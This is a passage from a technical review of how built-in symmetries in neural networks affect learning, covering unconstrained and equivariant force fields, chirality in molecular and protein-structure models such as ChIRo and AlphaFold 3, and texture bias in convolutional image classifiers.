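The networks also differed in ways unrelated to symmetry. The unconstrained network had 5 layers, GemNet-OC had 4, and EGNN and eSEN had 12. GemNet-OC used neighbors up to 10 ångströms away, and the others stopped at 6. The researchers tuned the training settings for three of the networks and took eSEN's from earlier work. The largest unconstrained network had 79 million parameters, about 355 times as many as the smallest unconstrained one. The largest eSEN had 3.7 million, about 8 times as many as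 the smallest eSEN, so eSEN's slope comes from a much narrower range of sizes.

The choice of unconstrained network may matter most. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh used a basic message-passing network that got worse with more layers, having set aside ordinary transformers because their training was unstable. Brehmer and colleagues compared two transformers that were much more alike and found that the exponents agreed. Their task was also different, so the two studies don't contradict each other, but together they support a constant advantage better than one that grows with scale.

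### Unconstrained force fields in 2026

The Point-Edge Transformer, or PET, is a stronger unconstrained design. For each atom, it applies attention to the atom's links with its neighbors. It learns to handle rotations from randomly rotated training examples. Bigi and colleagues trained a version with 730 million parameters on three large collections of materials.

The Matbench Discovery benchmark tests whether a model can pick out stable crystals. PET's F1 score, which penalizes both missed crystals and false alarms, was 0.924, and eSEN's was 0.925. On a measure of crystal vibrations, PET's error was 0.119 and eSEN's was 0.170. PET averaged its predictions over a set of rotations, but this significantly affected only the shapes of the optimized crystals. On SPICE, a collection of small molecules and protein fragments, a 190-million-parameter PET had lower energy errors than eSEN on all seven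 subsets and lower force errors on five. It needed three times as many passes through the data, but each pass took less compute, and Bigi and colleagues estimate that the total training compute was similar.

These results don't refute the exponents that Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured, because Bigi and colleagues did not measure how PET's loss changes with compute. But eSEN had the best exponent of the four networks, and a well-designed unconstrained model can evidently match eSEN on a comparable budget. This is a recent development. Ramlaoui, Saulus and colleagues (2024) trained an unconstrained network called FAENet on catalysts, and deepening it to as many as 26 layers improved neither its accuracy nor its equivariance.

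In *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*, Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026) studied what happens inside PET during training. They rotated each input in many ways, rotated the predictions back, and measured how much the results varied. This *equivariance error* is zero for a perfectly equivariant network. After training, it was typically 10% of PET's ordinary error for energy, 31% for forces and 26% for stress (the internal pressure and shear in a material). PET's slight dependence on the coordinate frame was therefore a minor part of its error. In this test, the network predicted forces and stresses directly. Most force fields instead calculate forces from the slope of the energy, so their forces rotate correctly whenever the energy is invariant.

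The symmetry appeared suddenly. For about the first 20 passes through the data, even the predicted forces stayed mostly the same when the structure rotated. Then they began to rotate with it, and at the same time the orientation-dependent part of the predicted energy fell almost to zero. The order-2 tensor part of the stress emerged only around pass 200.

Some targets were harder for PET to learn. Domina and colleagues constructed a quantity that stays the same under rotation but changes sign under inversion, and trained PET to predict it for 1,000 distorted copies of one small molecule. PET made no progress for about 120 passes and then learned quickly. It did not learn the order-8 part of the electron density in organic molecules, even after 2,000 passes. Its equivariance error still fell, because it predicted values close to zero and a prediction of zero is perfectly symmetric.

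PET normally receives the distance and direction of each neighbor. It learned the order-8 target once the researchers supplied angular functions of that direction up to order 4 or 8, though functions up to order 2 were not enough. This small change to the input left the network unconstrained, so it made the intended feature easier to learn without ruling out any alternative.

Abbott and colleagues trained PET on other properties, such as electric dipoles, magnetic shielding and electron densities, and found that larger versions had lower prediction errors and lower equivariance errors.

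### Sixty-four force fields and fourteen tests

*Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (Hänseroth and Dreßler, 2026) tests 64 pretrained force fields for properties that the true energy of any material must have. The 14 tests need no quantum calculations for comparison, because their correct answers follow from mathematics or basic physics. Each test converts a force field's deviation d from the correct answer into a score of exp(−d/λ), where λ sets how strict the test is. A perfect result scores 1, and a deviation equal to λ scores 0.37.

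The rotation test turned a cluster of 13 atoms in eight random ways and measured the average change in energy, in millielectronvolts, and the average error in the rotated forces, in millielectronvolts per ångström. The score is exp(−d), where d is the sum of these two averages. Most families with built-in rotation symmetry, including MACE and GRACE, scored above 0.98. The PET models and two other unconstrained families, ORB and AllScAIP, scored 0.000.

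A small deviation can be enough to produce a score of 0.000. Each score is an average over ten chemical elements, so 0.000 implies a d of at least 5 for every element, which corresponds to a combined deviation of at least about 0.005 in electronvolt units. For comparison, three specialized force fields in the same study had force errors between 0.055 and 0.151 electronvolts per ångström on new data. A force field can therefore score 0.000 even if its rotation error is well below its ordinary error, as Domina and colleagues found PET's to be. A deviation of 0.01 and one a hundred times larger would also both score 0.000.

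An equivariant design doesn't guarantee a high score either. Two versions of EquiformerV2, an equivariant transformer, scored only 0.05 and 0.02, probably because of rounding and numerical approximations. Fifty of the 64 force fields ran in single precision, which keeps about seven significant digits. Hänseroth and Dreßler warn that this lowers scores on the strictest tests.

Their parity test checks inversion. Stress involves two directions, the direction of a force and the direction that a surface faces. Inversion reverses both, and the two sign changes cancel, so the stress in a crystal and in its inverted copy must be equal. The researchers built a crystal with four atoms in each repeating cell and obtained each force field's stress σ for the crystal and σ′ for the inverted copy. They then calculated

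σ̄ = ½(σ + σ′), d = ‖σ − σ̄‖ / ‖σ̄‖, score = exp(−d/0.001).

A deviation of 0.1% therefore scores 0.37. The crystal's shape also helps identify the cause of a failure. Its symmetry requires all three shear components of the stress to be zero. A half turn of the crystal is enough to prove this for two of them, but proving it for the third takes a mirror reflection. If only the third is nonzero, the force field respects rotations but not reflections.

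MACE and GRACE scored 1.000 on this test. eSEN, which has rotation symmetry built in but not inversion symmetry, scored between 0.04 and 0.18. DPA-4-Pro scored 0.994 for rotation but 0.035 for parity. The two PET models scored 0.03 and 0.30, and the higher-scoring one beat every version of eSEN. So eSEN's built-in rotation symmetry gave it no advantage over PET on inversion. Averaging σ and σ′ removes the error exactly but requires running the force field twice.

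The overall scores ranged from 0.95 to 0.01, but they are a poor measure of whether a force field is useful. They are geometric means, so one failed test can pull them down. PET-OAM-XL, a version of PET, has an overall score of 0.11, although the ordinary average of its scores is 0.75. The Lennard-Jones potential, a simple textbook formula for the force between atoms, scored 0.99 but describes real materials poorly.

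### Whether the remaining error matters in simulation

A small frame dependence can change the outcome when a structure is in an unstable equilibrium. Titanium has a cubic crystal form that is stable only at high temperature. In a zero-temperature calculation, the forces on its atoms are zero by symmetry, so an equivariant force field leaves a perfect cubic crystal unchanged. When Bigi and colleagues let the crystal adjust freely under PET, a slight unevenness in the predicted stress tipped it into a quite different, stable form. Averaging over rotations and inversions only delayed this. The crystal stayed cubic when the researchers removed the symmetry-breaking part of the forces.

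Whether this counts as an error depends on the purpose. The crystal's move away from an unstable structure may be welcome in a search for stable ones, but it is a problem for anyone studying the cubic form. The form of titanium that is stable at low temperature shifted only slightly, and its calculated vibrations hardly changed.

Small shifts can also cause software to misidentify a crystal's symmetry. Bigi and colleagues used PET to optimize 256,963 crystals and checked whether software still detected their original symmetry. It did for 70% of the crystals at a tolerance of 0.01 ångström and for 88% at 0.1 ångström. For a version of PET that predicts forces directly, the figures were 16% and 81%. A workflow that detects the wrong symmetry may then analyze the crystal's vibrations along the wrong directions.

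In simulations of moving atoms, turning the structure to a new random orientation at every step keeps the errors from building up in one direction and adds almost nothing to the running time. Parity errors can matter more when the simulated cell is free to change shape. Hänseroth and Dreßler note that a false shear stress slowly pushes the cell's angles away from their correct values. Imperfect symmetry had little effect on spectra and most of the other measurable quantities that Abbott and colleagues calculated.

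Conservation of energy is a separate constraint, and breaking it has more serious effects. A network that predicts forces directly, without deriving them from an energy, runs two to three times faster, but its forces can add or remove energy during a simulation. Bigi and colleagues found that such models often performed worse in applications, even when their test errors were as low as those of models that derive forces from an energy. They recommend using direct forces mainly in the first stage of training or alongside forces derived from an energy.

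A model with exact symmetry can still produce an unstable simulation. Hänseroth and Dreßler took a small MACE model and retrained all its weights on 572 configurations of molybdenum disulfide with missing sulfur atoms. The resulting model had the lowest force error of the three retrained versions and still passed the rotation and parity tests to within numerical precision. But when they used it to simulate a crystal of pure sulfur at 300 kelvin, the temperature rose to nearly 2,000 kelvin within 100 steps, and the simulation broke down at step 140.

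## Molecules and proteins that differ only by reflection

A molecule and its mirror image have the same energy in empty space, so force fields can treat reflection as an exact symmetry. But the two can act very differently in the body, so a network that predicts how a drug behaves may need to tell them apart.

An object is *chiral* if no rotation can turn it into its mirror image, as is true of a hand. A chiral molecule usually gets its chirality from a carbon atom bonded to four different groups, which point toward the corners of a tetrahedron. Swapping any two groups gives the mirror-image arrangement. The two mirror-image versions of the molecule are called *enantiomers*, and they have the same atoms, bonds and boiling point. Chemists label the carbon R if its groups, ranked by a standard rule, run clockwise, and S if they run counterclockwise.

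Enantiomers, which are mirror-image forms of a molecule, act differently when they meet something else that is chiral, just as a right hand fits a right glove better than a left one. Proteins are chiral because living things build them almost entirely from amino acids of one handedness, labeled L (their mirror images are labeled D). If a drug fits a pocket in a protein, its mirror image would fit the mirrored pocket equally well, but the body doesn't contain the mirrored protein. *Field-based Molecule Generation* (Dumitrescu, Korpela and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ibuprofen, whose S form relieves pain and inflammation effectively while its R form does not. The paper also reports that about 27% of the molecules in GEOM, a large collection of drug-like molecules, have a chiral carbon.

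Reflection is therefore a correct symmetry for a network that receives the drug and the protein together, because reflecting both leaves the strength of binding unchanged. It is incorrect for a network that receives only the drug, since reflecting the drug alone can change how strongly it binds.

### Why distances and angles are not enough

All shifts, rotations and reflections of three-dimensional space form a group called E(3). Leaving out the reflections gives a smaller group, SE(3).

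Suppose a network's output f is a single number that is invariant under E(3). Let x be one enantiomer and M a reflection, so Mx is the other. Invariance requires f(Mx) = f(x). Rotating or shifting Mx doesn't change the output either, so the network must give both enantiomers the same score whatever their positions and orientations. Because they are in the same orbit, the earlier error bounds apply if their correct labels differ.

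Suppose a chiral carbon is at the origin, with oxygen at (1, 0, 0), nitrogen at (0, 1, 0) and hydrogen at (0, 0, 1). Reversing the z-axis moves the hydrogen to (0, 0, −1). Each neighbor is still at distance 1 from the carbon and √2 from the other two, and every angle at the carbon is still 90 degrees. Real bond angles are wider, but the argument is the same. A network that receives only distances and angles therefore gets identical inputs for the two mirror-image forms.

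Dumitrescu and colleagues prove that rotating or reflecting any molecule preserves the distances and angles between its atoms. A matrix Q that represents a rotation or reflection satisfies QᵀQ = I, where I is the identity matrix. If d is the difference between two atoms' positions, its squared length after the transformation is (Qd)ᵀ(Qd) = dᵀQᵀQd = dᵀd, the same as before. Angles are unchanged for the same reason.

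The determinant of the three neighbors' positions distinguishes the two forms, because it is 1 for the original and −1 for the reflection, and rotations don't change it. Its size measures the volume that the atoms span, and its sign gives the handedness. An SE(3)-invariant network can use both, but an E(3)-invariant one can use only the size.

Leaving reflections out of the group lets the network learn handedness but doesn't ensure that it will. The network can still give the determinant's sign a weight of zero, or use only the determinant's square. Even PET, the unconstrained force field, was slow to learn a quantity of this kind.

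Flexible molecules add another difficulty because the sign of one torsion angle is an unreliable guide to their handedness. The *torsion angle* of four atoms in a chain is the twist about the middle bond. Reflection changes a torsion of 60 degrees to −60 degrees, but so can rotation about the bond, and most single bonds rotate constantly at room temperature. This rotation changes the molecule's shape, or *conformer*, but not its handedness.

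In *Learning 3D Representations of Molecular Chirality with Invariance to Bond Rotations*, Adams, Pattanaik and Coley (2021) tested several networks on labeling carbons R or S, using 466,000 conformers of 78,000 enantiomers. SchNet, which uses distances, was right 54.5% of the time. DimeNet++, which adds bond angles, reached 65.7%. Both are E(3)-invariant. SphereNet, which also uses torsions and is only SE(3)-invariant, reached 98.2%.

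The 65.7% is consistent with the proof because the conformers of one enantiomer were not exact mirror images of the other's, so DimeNet++ could probably use incidental differences in shape as a proxy. In a related test, the researchers trained networks to group conformers by enantiomer. SchNet and DimeNet++ seemed to separate the two forms, but reflecting the conformers removed the separation. SphereNet's groups stayed separate after reflection but overlapped when the researchers rotated the bonds around the chiral carbon, so SphereNet could represent handedness, but its representation also depended on shape.

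### Can E(3)-equivariant models learn chirality?

Dumitrescu and colleagues studied networks that generate molecules. They trained each network to reproduce 48 molecules, all with a central carbon bonded to carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen and oxygen. They then computed the determinant for the oxygen, nitrogen and hydrogen in each generated molecule.

EDM, an E(3)-equivariant diffusion model, produced both mirror-image forms equally often, whatever their proportions in the data. It starts from random atom positions, which are as likely as their mirror images, and mirroring the input to any denoising step mirrors the distribution of its outputs. The final molecule and its mirror image are therefore equally likely.

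A second model, a graph network that received raw coordinates, lacked this symmetry. It began to distinguish the two forms but often placed the carbon and its three neighbors almost in one plane, which makes the determinant nearly zero and the molecule unrealistic. The researchers' own model matched the data. It represents a molecule as a three-dimensional image, with a blurred spot for each atom and bond, and processes the image with a convolutional network whose only built-in symmetry is shift symmetry.

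Because the image model lacked built-in rotation symmetry, its results depended on how the training molecules were oriented. When the researchers turned every training molecule to a standard pose, 91.5% of the model's outputs on a collection of small molecules had no electrically charged atoms, a basic check of plausibility. With random orientations, the figure fell to 82.6%, about the same as EDM's 81.9%. The chirality test was very small, and the models only had to reproduce molecules they had trained on.

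A later version of the paper has a broader title, *E(3)-equivariant models cannot learn chirality*. The claim holds for a network that takes one molecule's coordinates and outputs a number that reflection cannot change. It also holds for a generator like EDM that has no chiral input, but not for every E(3)-equivariant model.

One exception, as Adams and colleagues point out, is a model whose output changes under reflection. The determinant changes sign, f(Mx) = −f(x), which is a form of equivariance, as do some chemical properties. For example, enantiomers rotate polarized light by equal amounts in opposite directions, so a network that predicts the rotation could have this sign change built in. Its predictions for the two forms would then always be opposite, and training it on one form would also train its prediction for the other.

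Another exception is a model that receives a second chiral object. If the input contains both a drug and a protein, reflecting only the drug changes the distances between its atoms and the protein's, so a network that uses only distances can still score the two enantiomers differently.

### Canceling bond rotations while keeping handedness

Adams and colleagues chose the symmetry of their network, ChIRo, deliberately. The intended feature is a molecule's handedness, and the proxy is its incidental conformer. They looked for a group of transformations that changes the conformer but not the handedness, and chose rotations about the molecule's internal bonds.

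Three groups attached to a chiral carbon all turn together when the bond on its fourth side turns. Their torsions ψ₁, ψ₂ and ψ₃ therefore change by the same amount. ChIRo treats each torsion as the direction of an arrow in a plane, gives the arrow a length c and turns it by an extra angle φ, called a phase shift. It adds the arrows and keeps only the length of the sum:

r = ‖ Σₖ cₖ · (cos(ψₖ + φₖ), sin(ψₖ + φₖ)) ‖

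Turning the bond by 40 degrees turns every arrow, and therefore their sum, by 40 degrees. The sum's length r stays the same, so the network cannot use the bond's current position. ChIRo also receives bond lengths and the angles between neighboring bonds, which don't change when a bond turns either.

The phase shifts make r depend on handedness. Suppose the three torsions are 0, 120 and 240 degrees, their phase shifts are the same three angles, and every arrow has length 0.5. Adding each torsion to its phase shift gives arrows at 0, 240 and 480 degrees. Since 480 degrees is the same direction as 120, the arrows are evenly spaced and cancel, giving r = 0. In the mirror image, the torsions are 0, −120 and −240 degrees. The phase shifts don't change, because a small network computes them from the atoms and bonds, which are the same in both enantiomers. All three arrows now point at 0 degrees,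 and r = 1.5.

Without phase shifts, reflection would only flip the sum of the arrows upside down, so r would be the same for both enantiomers. Canceling the bond rotations would then have canceled the handedness too.

ChIRo labeled carbons R or S with 98.5% accuracy, about the same as SphereNet, but it did better than SphereNet on two harder tasks. The first was to predict which way a molecule rotates polarized light, using laboratory measurements for 15,000 pairs of enantiomers. The second was to predict which enantiomer in a pair binds more strongly to a particular protein according to docking software, using 34,500 pairs whose simulated scores clearly differed. Guessing would give about 50% accuracy on either task. In the table, "one conformer" means that each enantiomer appeared in training in only one shape.

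| Network | Rotation of light (%) | Stronger binder (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ChIRo | 79.3 | 72.0 |
| ChIRo, one conformer | 79.1 | 71.9 |
| SphereNet | 65.5 | 68.6 |
| SphereNet, one conformer | 55.2 | 63.0 |
| Tetra-DMPNN with handedness labels | 76.5 | 70.1 |

The one-conformer rows show how built-in symmetry reduces the data needed to learn the intended feature. SphereNet had to be trained on several shapes of each molecule to learn that shape did not matter. With only one shape per molecule, its scores fell by 10.3 and 5.6 points, while ChIRo's barely fell.

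ChIRo had a smaller lead over Tetra-DMPNN, which came within three points of it on both tasks. Tetra-DMPNN does not use three-dimensional coordinates and instead receives the handedness of each chiral carbon as a label. When a chemist already knows the handedness, supplying it directly may be nearly as good as designing a network to find it. Adding such labels to ChIRo did not improve its accuracy.

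Invariance to bond rotation assumes that turning a bond never produces a different substance, which is false for some molecules. A double bond cannot turn freely, so two groups can be fixed on the same side of it (the *cis* form) or on opposite sides (the *trans* form). These are different substances, but a half turn of the bond would convert one to the other, so r is the same for both. In other molecules, called atropisomers, bulky groups keep a single bond from turning, and the fixed twist makes the molecule left- or right-handed. ChIRo's symmetry would remove the intended feature in both cases. Adams and colleagues left these molecules to future work.

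### AlphaFold 2 and its frames

AlphaFold 2, developed at DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, report a median backbone error of 0.96 ångström in the CASP14 prediction contest, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. The model's input also includes related sequences from other organisms and sometimes known structures of similar proteins.

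The last part of the network represents each amino acid by a *frame*, a position and orientation fixed by three of its backbone atoms. All the frames start with the same position and orientation. Eight blocks with shared weights then move them into place, according to *A Model-Centric Review of Deep Learning for Protein Design* (Kyro, Qiu and Batista, 2025).

Each block uses *invariant point attention*. For every amino acid, the network computes a few points in that amino acid's own frame and converts them to shared coordinates. It then combines information across amino acids, giving more weight to pairs whose points are close together, and converts the result back to each local frame. Rotating or shifting the whole protein moves the frames and points together, so the distances and local results stay the same. The block then updates each frame in its own local coordinates, which makes the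 block equivariant to rotations and shifts.

Handedness comes mainly from the training loss, frame-aligned point error. For each amino acid, this loss places the predicted frame on top of the true one and measures how far every predicted atom is from its true position. Suppose an atom should be 1.2 ångströms above the plane of the three backbone atoms. In a mirror image of the protein, it is 1.2 ångströms below the plane after the frames are aligned, so the error is 2.4 ångströms. The mirror image has the correct distance between every pair of atoms, so a loss based only on those distances would be zero.

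AlphaFold 2 also builds each side chain from standard geometry by choosing torsion angles, so its output format effectively makes the handedness of each amino acid a hard constraint.

To find out which components mattered, Jumper and colleagues retrained the network without some of them and tested it on 87 protein domains from CASP14 and 2,261 other protein chains. Many components contributed to its accuracy. They credit the built-in geometry with helping the network learn efficiently from the limited number of known structures. The evidence that the frame-based part helped is weaker, because the team that built the next version reported that removing most of that part's complexity had only a modest effect on accuracy.

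### AlphaFold 3 without frames

That report comes from *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024). AlphaFold 3 predicts structures that can combine proteins with DNA, RNA, ions and *ligands*, the small molecules that bind to proteins. Its final stage is a diffusion network that works directly on the atoms' coordinates. The network learns rotation symmetry from randomly rotated and shifted examples, as PET does, and has no frames or built-in rotation symmetry.

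One reason for the change was that simplifying AlphaFold 2 had a modest effect. Another was that frames and side-chain torsions suit amino acids but become complicated for arbitrary molecules. AlphaFold 2 had also needed carefully tuned penalties to keep its structures chemically plausible. Training at low noise levels already teaches a diffusion network to get local details right, so the developers could drop these penalties. They found that the architecture did not need rotation symmetry and left it out for simplicity.

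AlphaFold 3 was more accurate than the previous version on proteins and much more accurate than standard docking software on ligands, so a predictor can be very accurate without built-in rotation symmetry. But the developers changed much else at the same time, so we can't tell from these results what the symmetry would have added.

Handedness was a weak point. On PoseBusters, a benchmark of 428 proteins with bound ligands, 4.4% of the predictions had the wrong chirality, even though the network received a reference shape of each ligand with the correct handedness. The developers also generated 25 predictions per structure and divided a prediction's ranking score by 100 if the ligand had the wrong chirality or overlapped the protein. A prediction with either error could therefore rank first only if the others were also flawed or had extremely low scores, so the error rate before ranking was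 presumably higher.

AlphaFold 3 can get handedness wrong because it does not use frames and standard side chains. It has to reproduce the handedness in the reference shape, and nothing in its architecture forces it to. Rotation symmetry would not have prevented these errors, because it does not determine which of two mirror images is correct.

### When the usual handedness is wrong

Peptides (short chains of amino acids) made from D amino acids can show whether AlphaFold 3 uses the handedness in its input. Nearly all amino acids in known protein structures are L, so a network can do well in training by always producing the L form.

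*Has AlphaFold 3 Solved the Protein Folding Problem for D-Peptides?* reports 3,255 experiments with D-peptides bound to ordinary proteins. Although the inputs explicitly specified the D form, AlphaFold 3 got the handedness wrong 51% of the time, about as often as random choice would. Generating more predictions didn't help, and the model's confidence scores didn't separate good predictions from bad ones. The 4.4% error rate on ligands is therefore a poor guide to performance on D-peptides.

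*HighRes_Builder*, which covers nonstandard amino acids, found that about 64% of the predicted handedness was correct, whichever method produced the reference shapes. It concludes that AlphaFold 3 consistently turns D amino acids into L ones. That fits the idea that the network learned "always L" as a proxy, but the 51% figure looks more like guessing. Both results show that the network often fails to use correct information about handedness.

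Chirality errors are one of several kinds of local geometry error. Goddard and Croll (2026) cite a white paper from Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that helped develop AlphaFold 3. In its test, AlphaFold 3's success rate on ligands fell from 0.42 to 0.13 after the company excluded predictions with wrong chirality, bad bond lengths or angles, or overlapping atoms. The figures don't show how much of the drop came from chirality alone.

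Some newer systems give the network more direct information about handedness. According to the software vendor Neurosnap, RosettaFold-3 represents chirality geometrically during both training and prediction, instead of relying only on R and S labels. This should make handedness easier to use, because the network no longer has to work out what a label implies about atom positions.

D-peptides are attractive as drugs because the enzymes that break down proteins don't recognize them, so they last longer in the body. Chemists already use reflection symmetry to find D-peptides that bind to a target protein. As *Cross-Chirality Generalization by Axial Vectors* (2026) explains, they synthesize the protein's mirror image, which is the difficult step, and search for an ordinary L-peptide that binds to it. The mirror image of that L-peptide is a D-peptide that must bind to the natural protein.

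The paper instead designs D-peptides with a diffusion model, by adding axial vectors to the ordinary vectors of an E(3)-equivariant network. Inversion reverses an ordinary vector, such as the direction from one atom to another. An axial vector, such as the cross product b × c of two ordinary vectors, stays the same because the reversals of b and c cancel. The product a · (b × c), the same determinant that distinguished the two forms of a chiral carbon, therefore changes sign under inversion. A network that freely mixes the two kinds of vector is no longer equivariant to reflections, so its success would not contradict the narrower claim about E(3)-equivariant models.

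*Cross-Chirality Generalization by Axial Vectors* describes a model that was trained only on L-peptides bound to L-proteins but could design D-peptides for L-proteins. The paper reports that the model outperformed existing tools in computer benchmarks and that laboratory tests confirmed that its designs can work.

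## Image classifiers, shift invariance and texture

A photograph of a cat still shows a cat if the cat moves a few pixels to the left. Shift invariance is therefore a correct symmetry for most photographs, and convolutional networks, the standard image classifiers of the 2010s, have it approximately built in. But researchers found that these networks often seem to recognize objects by texture, such as fur, while people rely on shape. If the built-in symmetry is the reason, then a correct symmetry can make a proxy such as texture easier to learn.

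A convolutional layer compares a small filter, often 3 by 3 pixels, with the image at every position and records the strength of each match on a map. When the image shifts, the map shifts with it, so the layer is equivariant. At the end of the network, *global average pooling* replaces each map with its average, which makes the output invariant to shifts.

If a filter outputs 1 for a patch of tabby fur and 0 for anything else, and it outputs 1 at 30 of 49 positions, its average is 30/49 wherever those positions are. Counting small patterns this way takes very little computation. The average doesn't preserve the arrangement of the ears, back and tail, so earlier layers must combine them into a single response to detect the cat's outline.

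Under the selection rule, shift symmetry alone favors neither fur nor outline, since both survive a shift. Cutting the image into small pieces and rearranging them preserves the fur but destroys the outline. A network that only averages evidence from small patches is nearly invariant to such rearrangements, so it can't use overall shape. Small filters make it easy to learn to classify this way, but shift invariance doesn't require them. In *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021) built an almost perfectly shift-invariant network whose filters were as large as the image.

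### Classifying from small patches

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, tested how well a network can classify images without using their overall shape. They used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They took ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer convolutional network, and replaced many of its 3 by 3 filters with filters that cover a single position. Each final feature then depended only on a patch 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, in images 224 pixels wide. The resulting network, BagNet, scores every patch for every category and averages the scores.

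With 17-pixel patches, BagNet's top five predictions included the correct category for 80.5% of images, as good as AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012. With 33-pixel patches, which each cover about 2% of the image, the figure was 87.6%, compared with about 93% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Some of the evidence BagNet used was clearly a proxy. For example, it often identified the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera.

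This shows that small patches contain enough information for ImageNet, but an ordinary network might still use shape. Brendel and Bethge therefore scrambled images into texture-like versions that people found much harder to recognize. The accuracy of VGG-16, one such network, fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. However, the scrambling method preserves statistics of a network's internal features, which favors the network, and it doesn't work for ResNets. When they masked several parts of an image, VGG-16 treated parts more than 30 pixels apart almost independently. Deeper and more accurate networks combined distant parts more.

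### A cat with elephant skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether people and networks classify images by shape or by texture. They made 1,280 pictures, such as a cat with elephant skin, using software that repaints one image in the style of another. Both people and networks assigned each picture to one of 16 categories. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% matched the shape for people, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

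The researchers then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the category. A ResNet-50 trained on these images chose the shape 81% of the time. The architecture was the same, so neither its filters nor its shift symmetry forces a network to prefer texture.

Small patches were much less useful on the repainted images. The BagNet with 9-pixel patches had a top-five accuracy of 70.0% on ordinary ImageNet, but only 10.0% on the repainted images after training on those images. ResNet-50's accuracy fell only from 92.9% to 79.0%. Limiting a network to small patches therefore prevents it from learning shape, but ResNet-50 does not have that limit.

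### What training contributes

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested whether shape is harder than texture for these networks to learn. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on pictures of large letters (the shape) made of small copies of another letter (the texture). On these images, shape was no harder to learn. Both networks learned to identify the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet needed less data to learn the large letter than the small ones.

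Random cropping, a standard augmentation, takes a piece covering between 8% and 100% of each training image and enlarges that piece. Small crops remove much of an object's outline but leave its texture. When ResNet-50 was trained on center crops instead, its share of shape answers rose from 19.5% to 28.4%. Other augmentations changed colors, blurred the image or added noise, all of which make texture less reliable. The table shows the effect of adding one change after another. Accuracy is based only on the network's top guess.

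| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape answers (%) | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random crops only | 19.5 | 76.6 |
| Color changes added | 25.8 | 76.9 |
| Blur added | 30.7 | 76.8 |
| Noise added | 36.1 | 75.9 |
| Crops of at least 64% of the image | 48.7 | 73.5 |
| Augmentation applied more often | 55.2 | 72.0 |
| Three times as much training | 62.2 | 71.1 |

Texture may be a legitimate clue on ImageNet, because many of its categories are dog breeds with similar outlines. That would explain the lower ImageNet accuracy in the last rows. On human-drawn sketches of the same categories, accuracy rose from 22.4% to 30.5%.

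Random cropping may thus teach a correct symmetry but also make a model more likely to rely on a proxy. Cropping moves objects around the frame, which encourages shift invariance, but it also cuts off their outlines. The loss of outlines, rather than the shifting, would explain the preference for texture.

Hermann and colleagues also replaced every convolution in ResNet-50 with attention, and the share of shape answers fell only from 23.2% to 20.2%. But the attention covered only a small neighborhood and used relative positions, so the new network had much the same reach and shift symmetry as the original. The experiment therefore rules out convolution itself as the main cause, but not the properties the two networks share.

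Pooling seems to lose some shape information. From ResNet-50's features just before global pooling, a simple classifier could identify the shape in 66.2% of the conflict images and the texture in 80.9%. It was less accurate on shape when it used the features after pooling. But AlexNet also lost shape information in its last layers, which don't use global pooling.

The area a filter covers can be changed without affecting shift symmetry. Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026), in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, still describe texture bias as inherent in convolution. They tested a network whose filters had gaps between their points, so each covered a wider area. Compared with the standard version, accuracy rose from 54.5% to 57.6% on sketches and fell from 71.5% to 45.0% on dog breeds. Widening only the pooling windows of an already trained network lowered accuracy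 on dog breeds by 12.8 points and didn't improve it on sketches. Some of that loss may be unrelated to texture, because the wider windows gave the filters inputs they had not been trained on.

### Objections to the conflict test

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) disputes that the networks preferred texture at all, and points to three problems with the experiments that used conflict pictures. The borrowed textures contain pieces of shape, such as the hands of a clock. The texture also fills the background, so it covers more of the picture than the object does. Finally, people answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them toward shape.

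*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) found that removing background texture substantially raised shape scores across 86 networks. The original score therefore depends partly on how much of the picture each feature fills, which is one of the ordinary forms of availability.

Burgert and colleagues weakened one kind of information at a time in 800 ImageNet photographs from 16 categories, instead of using images with conflicting cues. Cutting the image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the tiles disrupts large-scale shape, and a 6 by 6 grid also disrupts local shape. A smoothing filter weakens texture but keeps strong edges. The table gives the percentage of original accuracy that remained after each change.

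| Viewer | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Color removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| EfficientNet (convolutional) | 87 | 24 | 89 | 99 |
| Vision transformer | 93 | 64 | 92 | 98 |
| CLIP (trained on images with captions) | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, not texture, and that modern training reduces this reliance. The two ResNet-50 rows support the claim about training. The evidence that the networks rely more on shape than texture is weaker, because the manipulations were not equally strong. By the paper's measures, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. Shuffling also creates false edges between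 tiles.

The tiles in the 6 by 6 grid are about 37 pixels wide, slightly larger than BagNet's largest patches. BagNet shows that a network can classify images using patches this small if it is trained to do so. The drop to 28% suggests that an ordinary ResNet-50 uses larger structures, although the false edges may account for part of the drop.

Whether texture is a proxy also depends on the task. Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on satellite and aerial images relied much more on texture. Fields and residential areas differ in texture, so a designer may want the network to use it.

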